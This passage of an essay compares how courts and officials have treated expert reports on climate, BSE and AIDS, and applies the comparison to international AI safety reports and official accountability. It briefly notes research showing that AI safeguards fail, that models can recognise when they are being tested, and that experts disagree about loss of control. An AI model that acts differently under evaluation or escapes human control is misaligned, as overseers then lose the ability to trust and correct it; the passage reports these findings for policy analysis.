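Strong evidence mattered most when someone asked a court to make a government act. The Dutch judges could order a specific emissions cut because thousands of studies supported the climate panel's findings. Southwood's group had little evidence, so its report could not justify confidence in either direction. The AI reports contain both well-supported and weakly supported findings. Researchers have shown repeatedly that safeguards fail and that models can recognise tests, and officials can fairly be held to those findings.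 Researchers have much weaker evidence about how likely a catastrophe is.

Official endorsement of an expert report strengthened the case against a government, especially when the endorsement was specific. The Dutch government had endorsed emissions cuts of 25% to 40% by 2020, which left it little room to say that it had meant something else. Registering a drug is equally definite, but the Bletchley wording is looser. Endorsement doesn't show that a report is right, however. British ministers endorsed the Southwood report for years, which made it harder for them to admit that the evidence had changed.

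The climate range also carried weight because governments reaffirmed it from 2007 to 2015 while researchers went on testing the science behind it. Ministers' line on BSE was stable too, but only because they did not revise it. The safest things to say an official should have known would therefore be the statements in the AI reports that have survived new evidence, such as that experts disagree about loss of control.

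Publishing expert disagreement can both help and hurt officials. The 2026 report, which 29 countries helped to staff, gives the reasons of both the sceptics and the experts who are worried about AI. If a claimant asked a court to order a particular AI policy, the sceptics' reasons would be the government's best defence. But an official would find it hard to say that her advisers misled her, because the report includes both sides' reasons. By contrast, Mbeki's colleagues kept their doubts to themselves, and Hallett found that British advisers were not free enough to express theirs.
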